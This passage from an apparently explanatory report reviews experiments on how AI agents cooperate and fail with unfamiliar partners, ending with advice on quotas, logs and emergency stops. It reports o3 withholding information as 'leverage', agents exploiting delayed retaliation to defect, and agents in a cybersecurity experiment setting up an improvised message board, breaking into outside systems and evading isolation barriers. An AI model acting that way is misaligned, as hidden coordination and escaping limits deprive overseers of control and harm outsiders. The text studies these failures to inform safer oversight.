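
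A flexible agent is easier to exploit, however. Suppose each developer decides whether its agent will accept either concert or insist on the one it prefers. If two flexible agents settle on each concert equally often, and we ignore the rounds they need to agree, the average payoffs are:

| | Column accepts either | Column insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
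| **Row insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers now have much the same incentives as the drivers in Chicken. Each gains by insisting if the other gives way, but both do worst if both insist. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of such games, an agent can't be both fully robust to partners with other principles and impossible to exploit.

### Tests with strangers

The most extensive tests of reinforcement learners with unfamiliar partners use Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The paper's motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it. The proportion might change overnight if a competitor recalled its vehicles.

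Melting Pot trains agents together in an environment, then tests them in the same environment with strangers, which are agents that were trained separately and that they never met in training. Some tests add a few strangers to a group of the tested agents, and others put a few tested agents among strangers. Another kind of test fills every place with copies of one policy, which can expose agents that have specialised and depend on others to do the rest of the work.

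Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents with three learning algorithms in 21 environments. Except in purely competitive games, they also trained versions in which the group shared its rewards. The agents that shared rewards usually did worse with unfamiliar agents than those that had learned from their own rewards. In versions of the Stag Hunt and the concert game, two of the algorithms did about as well in training with shared rewards as with individual ones, but the agents trained on shared rewards fell closer to the level of random play when tested with unfamiliar agents. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

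Cleanup, where somebody has to clear waste before apples will grow, is an important exception to this finding. Only the collectively rewarded agents did significantly better than random there. The main score also excludes the strangers' rewards, which were higher on average alongside collectively rewarded agents. A developer who cares only about its own agents might therefore reject the ones that are better for everybody else. Exploitation isn't the only possible reason for the low scores, because a shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

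*Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 competition that used Melting Pot and aimed to test cooperation with new partners in unforeseen situations. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round had 51 scenarios they hadn't seen. The winner used fixed rules written for the particular environments.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its results. The top entries tended to get their high scores in scenarios that didn't require those abilities, while some lower-ranked entries were better at certain kinds of cooperation. These estimates depend on labels for the abilities each scenario requires, which Tešić and colleagues think need improvement. Even so, someone choosing an agent by its overall rank could easily have picked a poor partner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive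 Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that also tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but uses language-model agents.

### Conflicting conventions

Agents with no conflict of interest can also fail to coordinate with agents they weren't trained with. In the ambulance experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two versions of GPT-3.5 acted as drivers. Another model described each scene in words, and each driver chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The pair usually blocked the road when one driver had been trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules, while a pair without this training rarely did.

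The experiment compares a specialised pair, one American-trained driver and one Indian-trained, with an unspecialised pair. It doesn't test two American-trained drivers together or two Indian-trained ones, so it can't rule out that the extra training simply made the models worse at driving. But the specialised models often conflicted over which side to move to, which supports the explanation based on conventions. Hammond and colleagues also caution that the experiment leaves out the complex sensors and continuous controls of real vehicles.

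### Delayed replies

A delay in communication can weaken the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two language-model agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing a move every second. Each move took between 0 and 20 seconds to take effect and become visible to the other player. Each second, a player earned 5 points for defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. Defecting on a cooperator therefore earned 2 points a second more than mutual cooperation, so with a 5-second delay, a defector could gain at least 10 extra points before any retaliation took effect.

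The experiment used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials at each delay. Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. One-sided exploitation rose and then fell, while mutual defection hardly changed. The prompts instructed the agents to maximise their own reward and mentioned the delay, but didn't suggest taking advantage of it. In one trial, an agent noticed that its partner hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of patience, and defected.

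Both agents in a game always had the same delay, so they were exploiting late retaliation rather than a slower partner. A faster agent might well gain an advantage over a slower one, but that is an inference.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to the agents' forgiving style. When replies are slow, one defection is less likely to start a chain of retaliation. A simple model produces a similar curve by combining tit-for-tat with a temptation to defect that grows with the delay. But the set-up may also have contributed. The prompt showed only the last 15 seconds of changes, and at a delay of 20 seconds, a 60-second game has time for little more than one defection and one reply. All the agents also had the same assigned personality, which included high agreeableness. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that very long delays are safer than moderate ones.

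### Withholding help and giving up a task

Agents in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues did not even have an incentive to defect, yet o3 often withheld information that it could have shared without any loss. The notes that the agents wrote before acting suggest why. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules included no market. Such notes may be rationalisations rather than causes of o3's choices, but they are consistent with its behaviour.

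Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first gave agents an explicit rule to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information it shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings, along with public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the results as a percentage of perfect play, calculated from the changes the paper reports.

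| Model | Original instructions | Explicit rule | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |

GPT-5-mini's results do not fit neatly with Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that explicit rules help incompetent agents and bonuses help unwilling ones. Its main failing was withholding information, but it improved more with the rule, which also told it to share, than with the bonus. Each group consisted of ten copies of one model (self-play), so a mixed group might respond differently.

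Agents have also helped each other without being asked. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes a cybersecurity experiment in which agents in separate environments each had their own task of finding and exploiting weaknesses. They found ways to communicate, set up an improvised message board and divided the work. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented cases in which agents gave up their own chances of finishing. One agent doubted whether an experiment was worth its remaining running time, but the others kept urging it on. It carried out the experiment, which effectively ended its run.

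The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses. The models may give in to pressure because they were trained to be agreeable, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. i24NEWS gives no figure for how often such sacrifices occurred, so the cases show only that they can happen.

The two findings are compatible because the models and tasks were different. In both, the agents departed from their instructions. Yadav's agents were told to help the group and often didn't. The agents in the cybersecurity experiment were given separate tasks but formed a group anyway, and some of them also broke into outside systems, including the AI development platform Hugging Face. For the people running the experiment, this was closer to collusion than to teamwork. Whoever connects the agents therefore can't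 assume that a prompt will determine how much they cooperate, or with whom.

### What to settle before connecting the agents

A shared resource should have an owner who has the authority to decide who may use it and who bears the loss if it runs out. The experimental evidence is from the Commons Game, where the one agent that could keep others out also kept its stock of apples healthy. The claim that a company would look after a computing cluster or an energy reserve equally well is an inference from this result.

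Ownership should also determine who has to fix each failure. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent doesn't act as its owner wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together. A developer can correct control failures in its own agent, but cooperation failures may require a change to the shared rules. Legal responsibility for harm is harder to assign afterwards. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may both escape liability for harm that neither intended nor should have expected, and that dividing responsibility among several agents is a further problem. It seems sensible for the owners to agree in a contract beforehand on who is responsible, though no experiment here tests that.

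A prompt that limited how much each agent could take helped many language-model agents preserve the GovSim fishery, but the same kind of prompt failed with Llama-3-70B in the GovSim pasture. Contracts worked in *CoopEval*, where they were enforced automatically. Together, these experiments favour limits that software enforces, although none of them tested a quota on a real shared system.

The right quota depends on the resource. Unused computing time and road space are lost, so the owner can share out everything available at each moment. A budget doesn't grow back, so the quotas can't add up to more than the total. An energy reserve is most like the fishery, where the amount agents can safely take depends on how much is left.

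Fixed quotas can be dangerous in that last case. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely from a full lake of 100 tons, because the remaining 50 tons double before the next harvest. But if an accident reduces the stock to 80 tons, the same quotas leave 30 tons, which grow to 60. The second harvest leaves 10 tons, which grow to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. If each agent may instead take 9% of the current stock, the first harvest after the accident leaves 44 tons, which grow to 88, and the lake soon refills. These figures depend on GovSim's growth rule, and a real resource would need its own calculation.

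A quota also settles which idea of fairness applies. In the computing example, the scheduler could impose either equal shares or shares based on need. Both agents would then average 3 hours, compared with 1.5 and 1 when each follows its own rule. Stastny and colleagues' results support agreeing on a principle in advance, but not any particular principle.

Experiments support using cross-play tests to check how agents behave together when supplies are short. In the energy simulation, the groups preserved the reserve when its regrowth could match demand, but nearly all of them drained it when regrowth fell 17% short. A test with plentiful energy would not have revealed the problem.

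The outcome also depends on the mix of agents. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, one GPT-4o-mini agent among DeepSeek agents did no lasting harm, but three always caused a collapse. With four suppliers and five places in the group, there are 56 possible mixes, only four of which are self-play. Testing each mix ten times at two levels of supply would take 1,120 runs. An integrator who can't do that many could start with one newcomer in each established group and then try even mixtures. This order is a judgement about priorities rather than an experimental result.

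A few successful runs are weak evidence. A group that collapses in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of surviving ten runs. The tests should include a deliberately selfish agent and the delays that the real system will have, and the integrator should repeat them whenever a supplier changes its model. Because simple games may be poor tests, the tests should also resemble the agents' ordinary work. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy may keep developers from testing their agents together. The integrator may be the only party with access to all of them.

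Yadav and colleagues measured how often agents sent the information others asked for, which requires a record of every request and reply. A useful log would therefore include what each agent asked for, received and refused to share, and what remained of the resource. It should also show when each message was sent and when it arrived, since an agent that seems to ignore a defection may not have seen it yet. Lerer and Peysakhovich's results are a reason to record outcomes too, because two agents can make different moves and be equally cooperative.

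Each log entry needs to identify the agent reliably, and Hammond and colleagues propose agent IDs for this purpose. The improvised message board is a reason to monitor outside connections as well as the official channel. The log should also cover effects on outsiders, because agents that keep prices high together may look like excellent partners to each other. These recommendations are inferences from how agents have failed, and none of these studies compared systems with different logs.

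The integrator has to decide separately how much of the log the agents may see. In experiments, o3-mini did better with less information, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse.

**How to stop a run.** None of the experiments tested an emergency stop, so this advice rests on inference and on practice elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues cite the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets when prices move too sharply, and research on ways to undo an agent's actions. The stop control should be out of the agents' reach, since agents have already got around the barriers meant to isolate them. A named person should have the authority to use it without getting every supplier to agree.

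The stop should come well before the resource runs out. In the scarcest version of the energy simulation, the households' daily demand of 11 kWh exceeded regrowth by 1.83 kWh when the reserve was half full. At a quarter full, the reserve would regrow by only about 6.9 kWh, 4.1 kWh short of demand. The shortfall is therefore much smaller if the alarm sounds when the reserve first drops below half than if it sounds when the reserve is nearly empty.

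Stopping all the agents at once can also do harm. A halted payment agent may leave a purchase unfinished, and a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance. The integrator therefore needs to define a safe state for each system, and rehearse reaching it, before the agents share anything important.
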